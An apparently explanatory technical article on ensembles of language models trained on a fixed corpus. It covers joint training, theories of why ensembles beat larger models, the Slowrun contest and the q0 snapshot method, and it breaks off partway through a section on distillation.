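Ten models could also be trained jointly, as one network, to directly lower the loss of their averaged prediction. But in Kim and colleagues' early experiments, training ten models this way lowered the loss by only 0.02 nats compared with a single model. Ten independently trained models would lower it by about 0.21 nats if the 1/K curve for 300M models holds. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier also found that joint training helped little.

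The gradient may explain this. When a member trains alone, the error signal for its logits is the difference between its own probabilities and the correct answer. In joint training, every member receives the same error signal, which is the difference between the ensemble's probabilities and the correct answer, divided by K. Once the ensemble predicts a token well, no member learns much more from it, even one that would predict it badly alone. Joint training therefore does less to make each member a good predictor on its own, and the network behaves more like one large model.

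### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with several smaller networks, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. Only part of the model is active at a time, so it can have many parameters without a matching increase in compute per token.

A mixture-of-experts model resembles an ensemble, but its experts train together as parts of one model. Kim and colleagues at first argued, based on the result on joint training, that such a model was not guaranteed to have an ensemble's benefit. They expected any gain to come from leaving some experts inactive, which would act like dropout.

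For the conference version of the paper, Kim and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 300 million active parameters. It had eight experts per layer and used two for each token. They tuned its learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay in the same way as for an ordinary ("dense") model. Its loss was 3.577, and the dense 300M model in the same comparison had a loss of 3.587. The best weight decay was 1.6 for both, but the mixture-of-experts model needed 8 epochs and the dense model needed 16.

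The difference of 0.010 nats is only slightly more than the standard deviation between two runs of the same model. It is also small for the number of parameters added. Going by the published dimensions, the six inactive experts in each layer add about 220 million parameters, while a second independent 300M model would lower the loss by about 0.11 nats. But this was one configuration with the usual default router settings, so it is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general.

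### Averaging the parameters

An ensemble of K members takes K times as much compute to run as one member, because every member has to process the text. Averaging the members' parameters instead of their predictions would avoid the extra compute, since the result, called a soup, is a single model of the original size.

Soups of models trained from scratch hardly worked at all. Kim and colleagues tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy and SciQ, which cover school science, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance levels based on the usual number of answer choices:

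| Model | ARC-Easy | PIQA | SciQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Soup of two models | 26.6 | 54.8 | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| Soup of four models | 25.0 | 55.3 | 23.9 | 34.7 |
| Ensemble of two 300M models | 46.7 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 60.4 |
| Ensemble of four 300M models | 48.4 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 62.5 |

Averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a very poor one, partly because the units inside a neural network have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two models trained from different starting points may therefore learn a similar feature in different places, and averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated parameters.

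Kim and colleagues use loss basins, regions of parameter values with low loss, to describe when averaging models' weights works. It works when the models are in the same basin, but models trained from scratch end up in different ones. Models that continue training from a shared starting point are more likely to stay close together, and averaging their weights does work.

Other researchers have developed ways to merge models trained from scratch, but in the work that Kim and colleagues cite, distillation gave better results, though it used more compute. Kim and colleagues chose distillation to turn an ensemble into a single model because their setting has no compute limit.

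## Why an ensemble can beat one larger model

An ensemble's loss is always below its members' mean loss, but a larger network also has a lower loss than a small one, so this doesn't explain why the ensemble should beat the larger network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that independently trained networks learn different useful features. Yang and colleagues argue that repeated passes over the data add errors that differ between members, so averaging cancels them. However, a theorem about a simpler kind of model suggests that one large model should do better than an ensemble if its regularisation is well tuned.

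### Several cues for the same answer

Allen-Zhu and Li start from data they call multi-view, in which most examples contain several features, any one of which is enough to give the right answer. For example, a photograph of a car may show wheels, headlights and windows, but a few photographs show only some of these because of the camera angle.

Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. 80% of examples contain both features of their class, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. A network trained by gradient descent quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting values determine which. It then classifies 90% of the training examples correctly, and these contribute almost nothing more to the gradient. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises them by their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on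 the training data and 90% on new data.

Another network has a 50% chance of learning the other feature. If one member that recognises a feature is enough to make the averaged prediction correct, an ensemble of K networks makes a mistake only when all K have missed the same feature. Its expected error is 20% × 2^(−K), which is 10% for one network, 5% for two and 1.25% for four.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks when there are many classes. If a share μ of the examples is missing a feature, a single network's error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, and a moderately large ensemble's is at most 0.01μ.

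The theory also explains why training the members as one network can fail: after learning one feature, the combined network has little reason to learn the other. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary networks with random-feature models, which transform the input in fixed random ways and learn only how to weight the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

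| Type of model | One model | Ten trained separately and averaged | Ten trained as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-34) | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Random-feature model based on a small ResNet | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 |

For random-feature models, joint training works best because the combined model has more features available. For the ordinary network, joint training does worse than training a single copy. Joint training of a few wider networks did slightly better than one copy, by half a percentage point at most, but much worse than averaging.

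Another experiment tested whether images contain redundant features. Allen-Zhu and Li used the output of a trained network's middle layer as the input for new networks. When each new network received only 8 of the 64 channels, single-network accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%. Ensembling recovered most of this loss, with ensemble accuracy falling only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

These results explain why averaging helps, but they do not show that it works better than enlarging the network. In the same CIFAR-100 experiments, a single ResNet-34 with twice the width scored 77.0%, and an average of ten networks of the original width scored 76.9%. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, so the ensemble had about two and a half times as many parameters as the wide network. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the wide network scored half a percentage point higher than the ensemble.

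### How well the account fits language

Text plausibly has the same redundancy. A passage that mentions both the Seine and the French parliament gives two reasons to expect the word "Paris", and a model that has learned to use either one makes few mistakes in training. But Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence comes from images and synthetic data, and the evidence from language models is indirect.

Kim and colleagues offer the multi-view account as an explanation for their results. They suggest that members of a large ensemble do best with more epochs and weaker weight decay because overfitted members may learn different views of the data. This fits the theory, in which a network stops learning new features once it has fitted its training examples. The next token is rarely certain, so a language model keeps receiving an error signal from a passage until it has nearly memorised the text.

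In the closest test in language, training ten models jointly gained only 0.02 nats. That matches the image result, but it may be weak evidence about larger networks in general. If the ten models had 300 million parameters each, the combined network had 3 billion, and the fitted curve for regularised single models predicts a gain of about 0.12 nats at that size. Either the joint run was poorly tuned, or ten parallel networks with a shared loss use their parameters less effectively than one ordinary transformer.

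The theorem also only partly matches how ensemble members come to differ in practice. In the theorem, only the random starting values determine which feature a network learns. But Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit of ensembling by changing only the order of the text. Text order could also affect which cues a model learns first, but the proof does not cover this.

The multi-view account of language-model ensembles is a plausible hypothesis, but no one has yet identified separate cues in text and shown that different members of an ensemble learn different ones.

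### Shared errors and individual errors

Yang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on what the members learn. It divides the ensemble's squared error into a part that all members share and a part that differs between them:

$$L_K = L_{\text{shared}} + \frac{L_{\text{single}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{K}$$

Here K is the number of members and L_single is the expected squared error of one member. L_shared is the expected product of two different members' errors on the same input. Suppose one member's prediction is 3 too high and another's is 1 too high. Their mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the product of their errors is 3. The average of their predictions is 2 too high, so its squared error is 4, which matches the formula's 3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4.

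An infinite ensemble removes all error except the error its members share. The shared error includes whatever no member can learn, as well as mistakes caused by the particular training examples, since all members train on the same ones.

Yang and colleagues analysed random-feature models to find out how the two parts change during training. Each ensemble member has its own random features, but all members read the same examples in the same order in every epoch. The data are normally distributed, and there is no regularisation such as weight decay. The formulas for long training also assume squared error, as many parameters as training examples, and noise-free targets.

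Under these assumptions, the error that ensemble members share stays bounded, while a single model's error eventually grows as the square root of training time. The model first learns the patterns that vary most in the data. In later passes, it fits the remaining errors with combinations of features that hardly vary across the training examples, which requires ever larger weights. Those weights produce large errors on new inputs. These combinations depend on each member's random features, so the errors differ between members and averaging reduces them.

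The assumption of equal numbers puts the model at the peak of the double-descent curve. At any other fixed ratio, the growth levels off. The theory therefore describes the case where a single unregularised model performs worst and averaging can help most.

### How long to train and how many members to use

Larger ensembles should train for longer because averaging reduces the cost of overfitting. For one kind of target, the loss above the infinite ensemble's limit after a long training time t is approximately

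$$\frac{c_1}{t} + \frac{c_2\sqrt{t}}{K}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term is shared error that further training can still remove, and the second is the growing error that differs between members. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t = \left(\frac{2c_1K}{c_2}\right)^{2/3}$$

An ensemble with eight times as many members should therefore train four times as long.

Total compute is proportional to K × t, so this result also determines how to divide a larger budget. If t grows as K^(2/3), compute grows as K^(5/3), so the number of members, K, should grow as compute to the power 3/5.

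The exponents depend on how much the correct answer relies on weak features, meaning those that vary little across the data. The formula above applies when the target weights strong and weak features equally. Yang and colleagues also derived laws for the other cases, and the table applies all of them to a tenfold increase in compute:

| Target's weights on weaker features | Best training time for K members | Increase in members | Increase in training time per member | Fall in loss above the limit |
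|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Proportional to K | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Equal | Proportional to K^(2/3) | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Larger | Levels off | 10-fold | None | 10-fold |

In the last case, the shared error starts to rise after a certain point, so even an infinite ensemble should stop there. In every case, at least half of the increase in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, should go into more members.

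Language models follow the general pattern but not the precise laws. When Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of one to four transformers, the best number of epochs grew only as K^0.27, where K is the number of members. If that trend continued, a tenfold increase in compute should allow about six times as many members, each trained for 1.6 times as long. Kim and colleagues found that members of even an unlimited ensemble needed only twice as many epochs as a single model, which suggests that the best training time levels off instead. But they also used weight decay, which the theory leaves out.

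Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative. To make quantitative predictions, the theory would have to include learned features and the optimiser's behaviour, and convert its counts of features and examples into transformer parameters and tokens.

### The comparison with a twice-wide model

In Yang and colleagues' own test, an ensemble of four base models beat one model twice as wide by 0.16 nats. The test used no weight decay, so only stopping training early could keep the wide model from overfitting. The result therefore can't show whether an ensemble would beat a well-regularised large model.

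The constant learning rate may also have favoured the ensemble. It left noise in each model's parameters, and averaging several models removes some of that noise. A single model with a better schedule might therefore achieve part of the 0.16 nats gain.

Simulations of random-feature models have a similar limitation. Starting from models with half as many parameters as examples, Yang and colleagues found that adding models to the ensemble beat widening a single model at large budgets. But they widened the single model without regularisation, and only until it had as many parameters as examples.

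Kim and colleagues put the limit on loss at 3.34 for ensembles of 300M-parameter models and 3.43 for single models. A lack of regularisation in the single models cannot explain this gap, because the researchers tuned weight decay for each model size.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Regression theory predicts the opposite result. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a fixed total of M random features equally among K models. Each model draws its features independently and fits the same training examples by ridge regression. The ensemble averages the models' predictions and is evaluated by its squared error on new data.

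Let R(K, F, k) be the error of K models with F features each and a ridge penalty of k. The theorem states that, for any K′ smaller than K,

$$\min_k R\!\left(K', \tfrac{M}{K'}, k\right) \;\le\; \min_k R\!\left(K, \tfrac{M}{K}, k\right)$$

When the penalty is set to its best value separately on each side of the inequality, the lowest achievable error rises with the number of models, so a single model with all M features is best. The inequality is strict as long as there is something to learn.

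The proof uses a formula for the expected error that is accurate when there are many examples and features. It assumes that the random features behave like random Gaussian projections of an infinite set of underlying features. Unlike Yang and colleagues' laws for long training, the theorem allows noisy answers and any ratio of features to examples.

Enlarging one model, like averaging several, reduces the variance caused by the random features. Ruben and colleagues show that enlarging reduces it faster if the penalty changes to keep the rest of the error constant. They checked this theorem on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total. At the best penalty, dividing the features among more models always increased the error.

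The theorem also shows that no ensemble of random-feature models can beat a single model with infinitely many features and the best penalty. In Kim and colleagues' corresponding comparison of limits, the ensemble did better.

When each model has far more features than there are examples, dividing them costs very little. With noiseless data and a small penalty, the error is approximately

$$R_\infty + \frac{c}{KF}$$

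where c is a constant, so only the total number of features matters. Kim and colleagues' results have a similar form, because the gap to the limit shrinks roughly as 1/N for larger models and 1/K for larger ensembles. But in the theory, both approach the same limit, R_∞. In their experiments, the ensemble's limit is 0.09 nats lower.

### Which condition fails?

The theorem applies only if the single model has the best possible regularisation, and Kim and colleagues may not have found it. They searched a coarse grid, used one decay value for the whole model and did not try dropout, which they expected to improve results.

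Better regularisation might close part of the gap. Input masking lowered the loss of a strongly regularised 1.4B model by 0.03 nats, a third of the 0.09-nat gap, though it might improve the ensemble's members too. The ensemble wasn't perfectly tuned either, and better settings lowered its limit from 3.34 to 3.27.

Ruben and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty, adding members, features or examples always lowers the error. This provides another check on the tuning. Kim and colleagues' results with tuned weight decay follow the same pattern, which they probably would not if poor regularisation fully explained the ensemble's advantage.

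The theorem's assumption of fixed features is more likely to fail for transformers. A transformer learns its features, and its training can end in many different solutions, whereas ridge regression has only one solution for a given set of features. As random-feature models grow, they converge on the same predictions, which removes the benefit of averaging them. Ruben and colleagues expect any violation of their theorem in deep networks to come from feature learning, because networks that barely change their features behave like the models in the proof. They also suggest that overfitting could cause violations in other types of model.

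Feature learning alone does not make an ensemble better than one larger model. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language networks that learn features, mostly on fresh data, and found that single wide networks did better than ensembles of narrow ones. Averaging removed the differences caused by random starting values, but the narrow networks also shared errors that the wide ones did not have.

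Results changed when Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers for many epochs on the same 50,000 images, with noise in half the labels. Some ensembles of narrow networks then beat ensembles of wider ones. They suspect that this happens only when networks reuse data. Text resembles data with noisy labels in that the same context can have different continuations. But Vyas and colleagues compared ensembles only with other ensembles, and the wider networks may just have needed stronger regularisation.

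The most plausible explanation is therefore that transformers learn features and also reuse their data. Separate runs over the same text can learn different features, and a larger single model doesn't recover all of them. If so, the multi-view account would describe where the individual errors in Yang and colleagues' formula come from. Equally accurate networks can still make different mistakes, so this explanation is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that their networks' accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points between runs, which they use to argue against explanations based on variance.

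The theorem might also hold if Kim and colleagues overestimated the loss of large single models. Their limit of 3.43 depends heavily on their largest model, whose unusual shape may have raised its loss. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, shape changed the loss by 0.06 nats, which is two-thirds of the 0.09-nat gap. A fairer test would compare ensembles with larger models of a consistent shape, and tune dropout and masking as well as weight decay for both.

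## Collecting many models from a few training runs

Kim and colleagues trained every member of their ensembles from scratch. It takes less compute to save several copies of a model, called snapshots, during a single run and average their predictions. The q0 method does this. It came from Slowrun, a public contest for training on a small, fixed corpus.

### The Slowrun contest

Entrants in Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) train on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest validation loss wins. The name plays on speedruns, contests to train a model in the shortest time with plenty of text. The main track allows up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of a one-epoch baseline. Other tracks allow eight H100s for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

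The research group Q Labs launched the contest on 26 February 2026 with a model based on Kim and colleagues' recipe. Q Labs replaced AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, because Muon did better over several epochs. A 1.4B model beat a 2.7B one with weak regularisation, but the 2.7B model did better with strong weight decay. Dropout helped further, as Kim and colleagues had expected, though Q Labs does not say by how much. The launch model had 2.7 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.6 and a dropout rate of 0.1, and reached a loss of 3.402 in 47 minutes. The 15-minute track opened a few days later with a 300M model at 3.428, only 0.026 nats worse than the launch model, which had nine times as many parameters.

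Q Labs converts losses into data efficiency using a reference curve from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. The curve, published in *q0*, shows the lowest loss among three model sizes for each amount of text. The loss is 4.73 at 100 million tokens, 3.37 at 400 million, 3.05 at 1 billion and 2.89 at 2 billion. An entrant who reaches a loss of 3.05 with 100 million tokens therefore has a data efficiency of 10.

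On this curve the launch model has a data efficiency of 3.9. The 2.4 reported at launch doesn't fit the curve and was probably calculated from a different baseline. The nanochat models appear to have been trained on their text only once, whereas Kim and colleagues' baseline could be trained on the same text repeatedly. That makes nanochat an easier baseline to beat, so Slowrun's figures are not comparable with the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues reported for five 1.4B models.

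The table lists the main track's records up to late April, with data efficiency calculated from the nanochat curve:

| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7B model | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaging logits | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 2 March | New activation function and value projections | 3.218 | 5.8 |
| 4 March | Extra connections between layers, gated attention | 3.185 | 6.4 |
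| 5 March | Each model trains 1.5 times as long | 3.166 | 6.9 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 13 March | Ten models, some layers run repeatedly | 3.089 | 8.9 |
| 18 March | Twelve models | 3.081 | 9.1 |
| 19 March | More repeated layers, larger models | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 31 March | Twenty models, averaging probabilities | 3.024 | 11.0 |
| 23 April | More models, further changes to architecture and optimiser | 3.001 | 12.1 |

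Better single models account for much of this progress. On the one-hour track, a series of small changes lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, a gain of 0.21 nats, compared with 0.14 nats from averaging eight launch models. The first change, reshuffling the text every epoch, lowered the loss to 3.376, which supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion that a fixed order had hurt their results. Later entrants lowered the loss a little further by averaging a model's parameters over the last part of its run, which avoids the problem with soups of separately trained models.

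Another change, called looping, runs some layers several times for each token. In the 19 March version, Q Labs trained a 30-layer model normally for half the run. After that, each token went through layers 0 to 24, then repeated layers 15 to 24 four more times, and finished with layers 25 to 29. Looping adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total and matched the nanochat baseline trained on a billion tokens.

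Many of the records involved several changes at once, so the table can't show how much each change helped. For instance, the switch from averaging logits to averaging probabilities came with an increase to twenty models. Entrants also choose their changes by the effect on the same validation text, which probably makes the records look slightly better than they are.

### Cycles and snapshots

Bishwas Mandal and three colleagues described their method in *q0* in June 2026. Their main experiment trains two models from different random starting values for 128 epochs each. Each run is divided into 64 cycles, and each cycle lasts two epochs, or roughly 400 to 500 steps. A snapshot is saved at the end of every cycle, so the two runs produce 128 snapshots. The same 256 epochs would be enough to train eight independent models for 32 epochs each.

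Within a cycle, the learning rate η falls and the weight decay λ rises. At step s of a cycle with S steps,

$$\eta = \eta_{\max}\left[0.08 + 0.92\left(1-\frac{s}{S}\right)\right], \qquad \lambda = \lambda_{\max}\left[0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{s}{S}\right]$$

Each cycle ends with a low learning rate, as an ordinary run does, so each snapshot is a usable model. The learning rate then jumps back to its peak, which moves the parameters somewhere new. At each restart the software also adds random noise to the parameters. The size of the noise falls from 25% to 5% of the parameters' standard deviation over the run.

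Huang and colleagues introduced snapshot ensembles in 2017, saving a model at the end of each learning-rate cycle. A newer idea is to move weight decay in the opposite direction to the learning rate. Mandal's team argues that weak decay lets the model explore early in the cycle, and strong decay then pulls the parameters towards smaller values just before the snapshot.

This explanation may be wrong. Under the usual convention, weight decay shrinks the parameters by the fraction ηλ at each step. This fraction falls almost ninefold during a cycle because the learning rate η falls much further than the decay λ rises. The paper does not report a run with constant decay, so the benefit of the rising decay is unknown.

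Snapshots from one run resemble each other more than separately trained models do, which limits the gain from averaging them, so q0 adds a second run from a new starting point.

### Learning from the previous snapshot

After the first eight cycles, each model trains partly on the text and partly on the predictions of the snapshot before it. *q0* calls this chain distillation. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{prev}}^{(T)} \,\big\|\, p^{(T)}\right)$$

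L_text is the ordinary next-token loss (plus, in these experiments, a smaller loss for predicting a token further ahead). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model's probabilities to those of the previous snapshot, whose parameters stay fixed during the cycle. The weight α is 0.45.

Both models divide their logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At the chosen value of 1.2, a prediction of 0.90 and 0.10 for two tokens becomes 0.86 and 0.14. Dividing by T also makes the gradients smaller, and the factor T² offsets this.

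The previous snapshot learned from the same 100 million tokens, so it is not obvious why copying it should help. One suggestion in the paper is that its probabilities for the wrong tokens carry useful information. The training text shows only that "sofa" came next in some sentence, whereas the snapshot may also give some probability to "couch" and "chair". The other is that the snapshot's confidence in the correct token changes how much weight each example gets. Blending in the snapshot's predictions also means that the new model is no longer trained to put all its probability on the one token in the text, which should discourage memorisation.

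Chain distillation makes each snapshot better, which outweighs the harm to the ensemble from making successive snapshots more alike. Without chain distillation, the loss of the 256-epoch ensemble rises from 3.0034 to 3.0283.

### Choosing and weighting the members

Kim and colleagues gave every member of an ensemble equal weight. q0 fits the weights on about 132,000 tokens of held-out text that no snapshot trains on. Each snapshot i has a weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and the fit minimises the loss of the weighted average:

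$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\ln\left(\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}\right)$$

F is the held-out text, and p_{i,t} is the probability that snapshot i gives to the correct token at position t. Fitting the weights takes 300 optimisation steps on stored probabilities, which uses very little compute. For a smaller ensemble of K members, q0 keeps the K snapshots with the largest weights and rescales those weights to sum to 1.

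The sum is inside the logarithm, so a snapshot gets a large weight for doing well where the others do badly. Suppose snapshots A and B both give the correct token a probability of 0.6 at one position and 0.2 at another. Each has a mean loss of 1.06 nats, and so does their average. Snapshot C gives 0.15 and 0.5 at the same positions, for a worse mean loss of 1.30. But averaging A with C gives probabilities of 0.375 and 0.35, for a mean loss of 1.02.

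For ensembles of eight, q0's selection shares only two snapshots with that of a simpler method, which picks the eight with the lowest individual loss. The other six that q0 picks have clearly higher individual losses, but its ensemble is better. q0's fitted weights beat the simpler method at every ensemble size, and by the most for small ensembles.

Small ensembles are also more practical to run. The best q0 result uses all 128 snapshots, which have 230 billion parameters in total, but ensembles of 16, 32 or 64 are only slightly worse. Distilling the ensemble into one model would remove the extra compute needed to run it, but the team did not try this.

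The held-out tokens are in addition to the 100 million used for training, and the baseline ensemble doesn't use them. They add 0.13% more text, which is too little to explain much of the gain.

### How much q0 gains

The experiments in *q0* use a model with 1.8 billion parameters and measure loss on 10 million held-out tokens. The baseline averages the probabilities of eight independent models with equal weights. Sixteen models, trained for 16 epochs each, did worse.

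| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Perplexity | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models | 256 | 3.0476 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| q0 without chain distillation | 256 | 3.0283 | 20.7 | 10.8 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.0034 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| q0 with five runs | 960 | 2.9870 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

At 256 epochs q0's advantage is 0.044 nats, and chain distillation accounts for 0.025 of that. Almost all the results come from one training run per configuration, but repeat runs differed by only about 0.001 nats, so the differences in the table are real. They look larger when expressed as data efficiency because the nanochat curve is nearly flat in this range, where going from 1.0 to 1.4 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.08 nats.

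q0 reaches the baseline's loss after about 56 epochs, which is 4.6 times fewer. With only eight members, the same number as the baseline, it needs about 67. Both figures are interpolated between measured points.

The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in epochs. q0 runs its ten middle layers five times per token from the start of training, while the baseline does so only in the second half, because starting earlier had not improved the baseline. A q0 model therefore runs 70 layers per token, compared with an average of 50 for the baseline. Chain distillation adds a forward pass through the previous snapshot, which takes about a third more compute in the cycles that use it. On this rough count, 256 epochs of the baseline take about 2.6 times as much compute as 56 epochs of q0. At 256 epochs each, q0 takes about 1.8 times as much compute as the baseline. Storing the snapshot's predictions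 for reuse in the second epoch of a cycle would save some of the compute that distillation adds.

The baseline may also be weaker than necessary. Its members use the same peak learning rate and weight decay as q0, but the team tuned q0's distillation settings at exactly this budget and the paper reports no search for the weight decay that suits an ensemble of eight. Kim and colleagues found that retuning the members for ensembling lowered the limit for their 300M ensembles by 0.07 nats, more than q0's whole advantage. They used different models, text and a different optimiser, though, so retuning might gain less here.

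The baseline also leaves out distillation from one model to the next, which Slowrun entrants had used since March. The 23 April record of 3.001 was already slightly below q0's 256-epoch result, and its description mentions more models but no cycles. Its total number of epochs is unpublished, so we can't tell from it which method is more efficient, but it suggests that an ensemble of separate runs can reach about the same loss with enough compute.

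In the fixed-corpus problem, only the lowest reachable loss counts, so speed is irrelevant. There is good evidence that q0 is faster, but the evidence that it has a lower limit on loss is weak, since nobody has scaled up a well-tuned ensemble of separate runs far enough to compare. q0's returns also shrink as epochs increase. Going from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by 0.016 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per doubling.

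Later work suggests that the method also works on data other than text. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, applied much the same recipe to molecules, DNA and crystal structures, all written as sequences of symbols. The usual recipe in each field would need up to 56 times as much unique data to match it for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

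In Satheesh and colleagues' experiment on 20 million tokens of molecular data, a baseline with a tuned amount of repetition had a loss of 0.6095. Individual snapshots levelled off near 0.600, and averaging 64 of them gave 0.5935, so about 60% of the improvement came from better individual models and 40% from averaging. When they removed one component at a time, snapshots and looping mattered most. Chain distillation helped most when data was scarcest, which may be why it helps q0 so much on 100 million tokens of text.

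### Dividing a budget of epochs

A developer using q0 has to choose the length of each cycle, the number of cycles and the number of separate runs. Two epochs per cycle consistently worked best in Mandal's experiments. The best number of runs rose with the total budget: one run up to about 128 epochs, two up to about 256 and three up to about 512.

A new run needs many epochs before its snapshots are good enough to help the ensemble, so splitting a small budget across several runs wastes compute. But if a run is very long, its later cycles move away from good solutions, and the snapshots get worse and less varied.

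*q0* sums up the pattern as one more run for each doubling of the budget:

$$\text{runs} \approx \max\left(1, \left\lfloor \log_2\frac{E}{64} \right\rfloor\right)$$

where E is the total number of epochs. The brackets mean rounding down, but this gives one run too few for most budgets. At 200 epochs the formula gives one run, while the experiments favoured two. Rounding up fits the measured ranges better. The exact number matters little beyond three runs, because the differences are then about 0.001 nats, no larger than those between repeats of the same run.

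Most developers make only a few passes over their text, which leaves no room for dozens of cycles. The same 1.8B model gave these results for budgets of one and four epochs:

| Epochs | Method | Members | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | 1 | 3.802 |
| 1 | Ordinary training, with snapshots in the last 0.15 epochs | 4 | 3.765 |
| 4 | Ordinary training | 1 | 3.365 |
| 4 | Four independent models, one epoch each | 4 | 3.687 |
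| 4 | Two independent models, two epochs each | 2 | 3.501 |
| 4 | Two cycles of two epochs | 2 | 3.360 |
| 4 | Three ordinary epochs, then snapshots in the last one | 4 | 3.326 |

Training independent models is a poor use of such a small budget. Averaging four one-epoch models lowers the loss by 0.115 nats compared with one of them, while training a single model for all four epochs lowers it by 0.437. The best plan is to train one model normally and use several snapshots saved near the end, which lowers the loss by a further 0.04 nats at either budget. At eight epochs, four two-epoch cycles do equally well, and with larger budgets the full method works best.

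Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, combined the two schedules by training normally for the first half of a run and cycling the learning rate once per epoch in the second. Cycling worked better than holding the learning rate at its peak, and averaging the snapshots' predictions lowered the loss further without extra training. They suspect that paths of low loss connect good solutions, so a short cycle is enough to get from one to another.

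## Distilling many models, or one model's own output, into a single model

Because an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, Kim and colleagues trained a single new model partly on text that the ensemble's members had generated. The new model had only 300 million parameters but kept most of the ensemble's advantage. More surprisingly, a new model also improved when its only teacher was one model of the same size trained on the same corpus.

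### Two ways to learn from a teacher

One form of distillation matches probabilities. Teacher and student read the same passage from the corpus, and training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's probabilities q at every position:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{corpus}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\right]$$

Developers usually combine a loss for imitating the teacher with the ordinary next-token loss, as in q0's chain distillation. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) found that using the imitation loss alone generally did worse than combining the two.

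The other form, sequence-level distillation, trains the student with the usual next-token loss on text that the teacher generates. Averaged over everything the teacher could write, this loss equals the divergence of p from q plus a constant, so both forms push the student towards the teacher. Matching gives the student a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but only for passages in the corpus, which it rereads in every epoch. Generated text is a noisier signal because it gives the student just one sampled token per position, but the teacher can generate an unlimited supply of new passages.

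Kim and colleagues used generated text. They describe this as a preliminary demonstration and point to methods that might work better, including matching probabilities.

### From eight models to one

The teacher was an ensemble of eight 300M models with a loss of 3.32. Each was trained for 32 epochs with a weight decay of 0.8, settings that suit a large ensemble. The models generated 10 billion tokens of text, about 48 times the size of the corpus. They did this without a prompt and at a temperature of 1, which means that they sampled each token with the probability they gave it.

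A fresh 300M student then trained on a mixture of real and generated text. The best mixture had nine generated batches for every real one. The student made 16 passes over the 209 million real tokens, so it processed

$$16 \times 209\text{ million} \times (1+9) \approx 33.4\text{ billion tokens}$$

About 30 billion of these tokens were generated, so the student read the generated pool up to three times. Kim and colleagues would have preferred new text throughout, but generating it was too slow.

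The student reached a loss of 3.36, while the best 300M model trained only on the corpus had a loss of 3.57. The share of the ensemble's gain that the student kept is

$$\frac{3.57-3.36}{3.57-3.32} = \frac{0.21}{0.25} = 84\%$$

The published figure is 83%, presumably calculated from unrounded losses. The student did about as well as an ensemble of four 300M models, and its loss was lower than the 3.43 that the fitted curve predicts for a single regularised model of unlimited size.

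Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the model, but not to train it. By the usual approximation, training took about 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP for the eight teachers and 6 × 10^19 for the student, and generating the text took another 0.6 × 10^19. The total is 27 times the training compute of the best ordinary 300M model.

#### The student did not simply copy the ensemble

The ensemble can generate text by averaging all eight models' logits before sampling each token, or each model can generate its own passages. Kim and colleagues tried both, and the student did better with passages from individual models.

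This is odd, because the loss of 3.32 belongs to the averaged model. A student that perfectly copied the pooled passages would give a text x the average of the eight probabilities P_k(x) for the whole text, and its loss would satisfy

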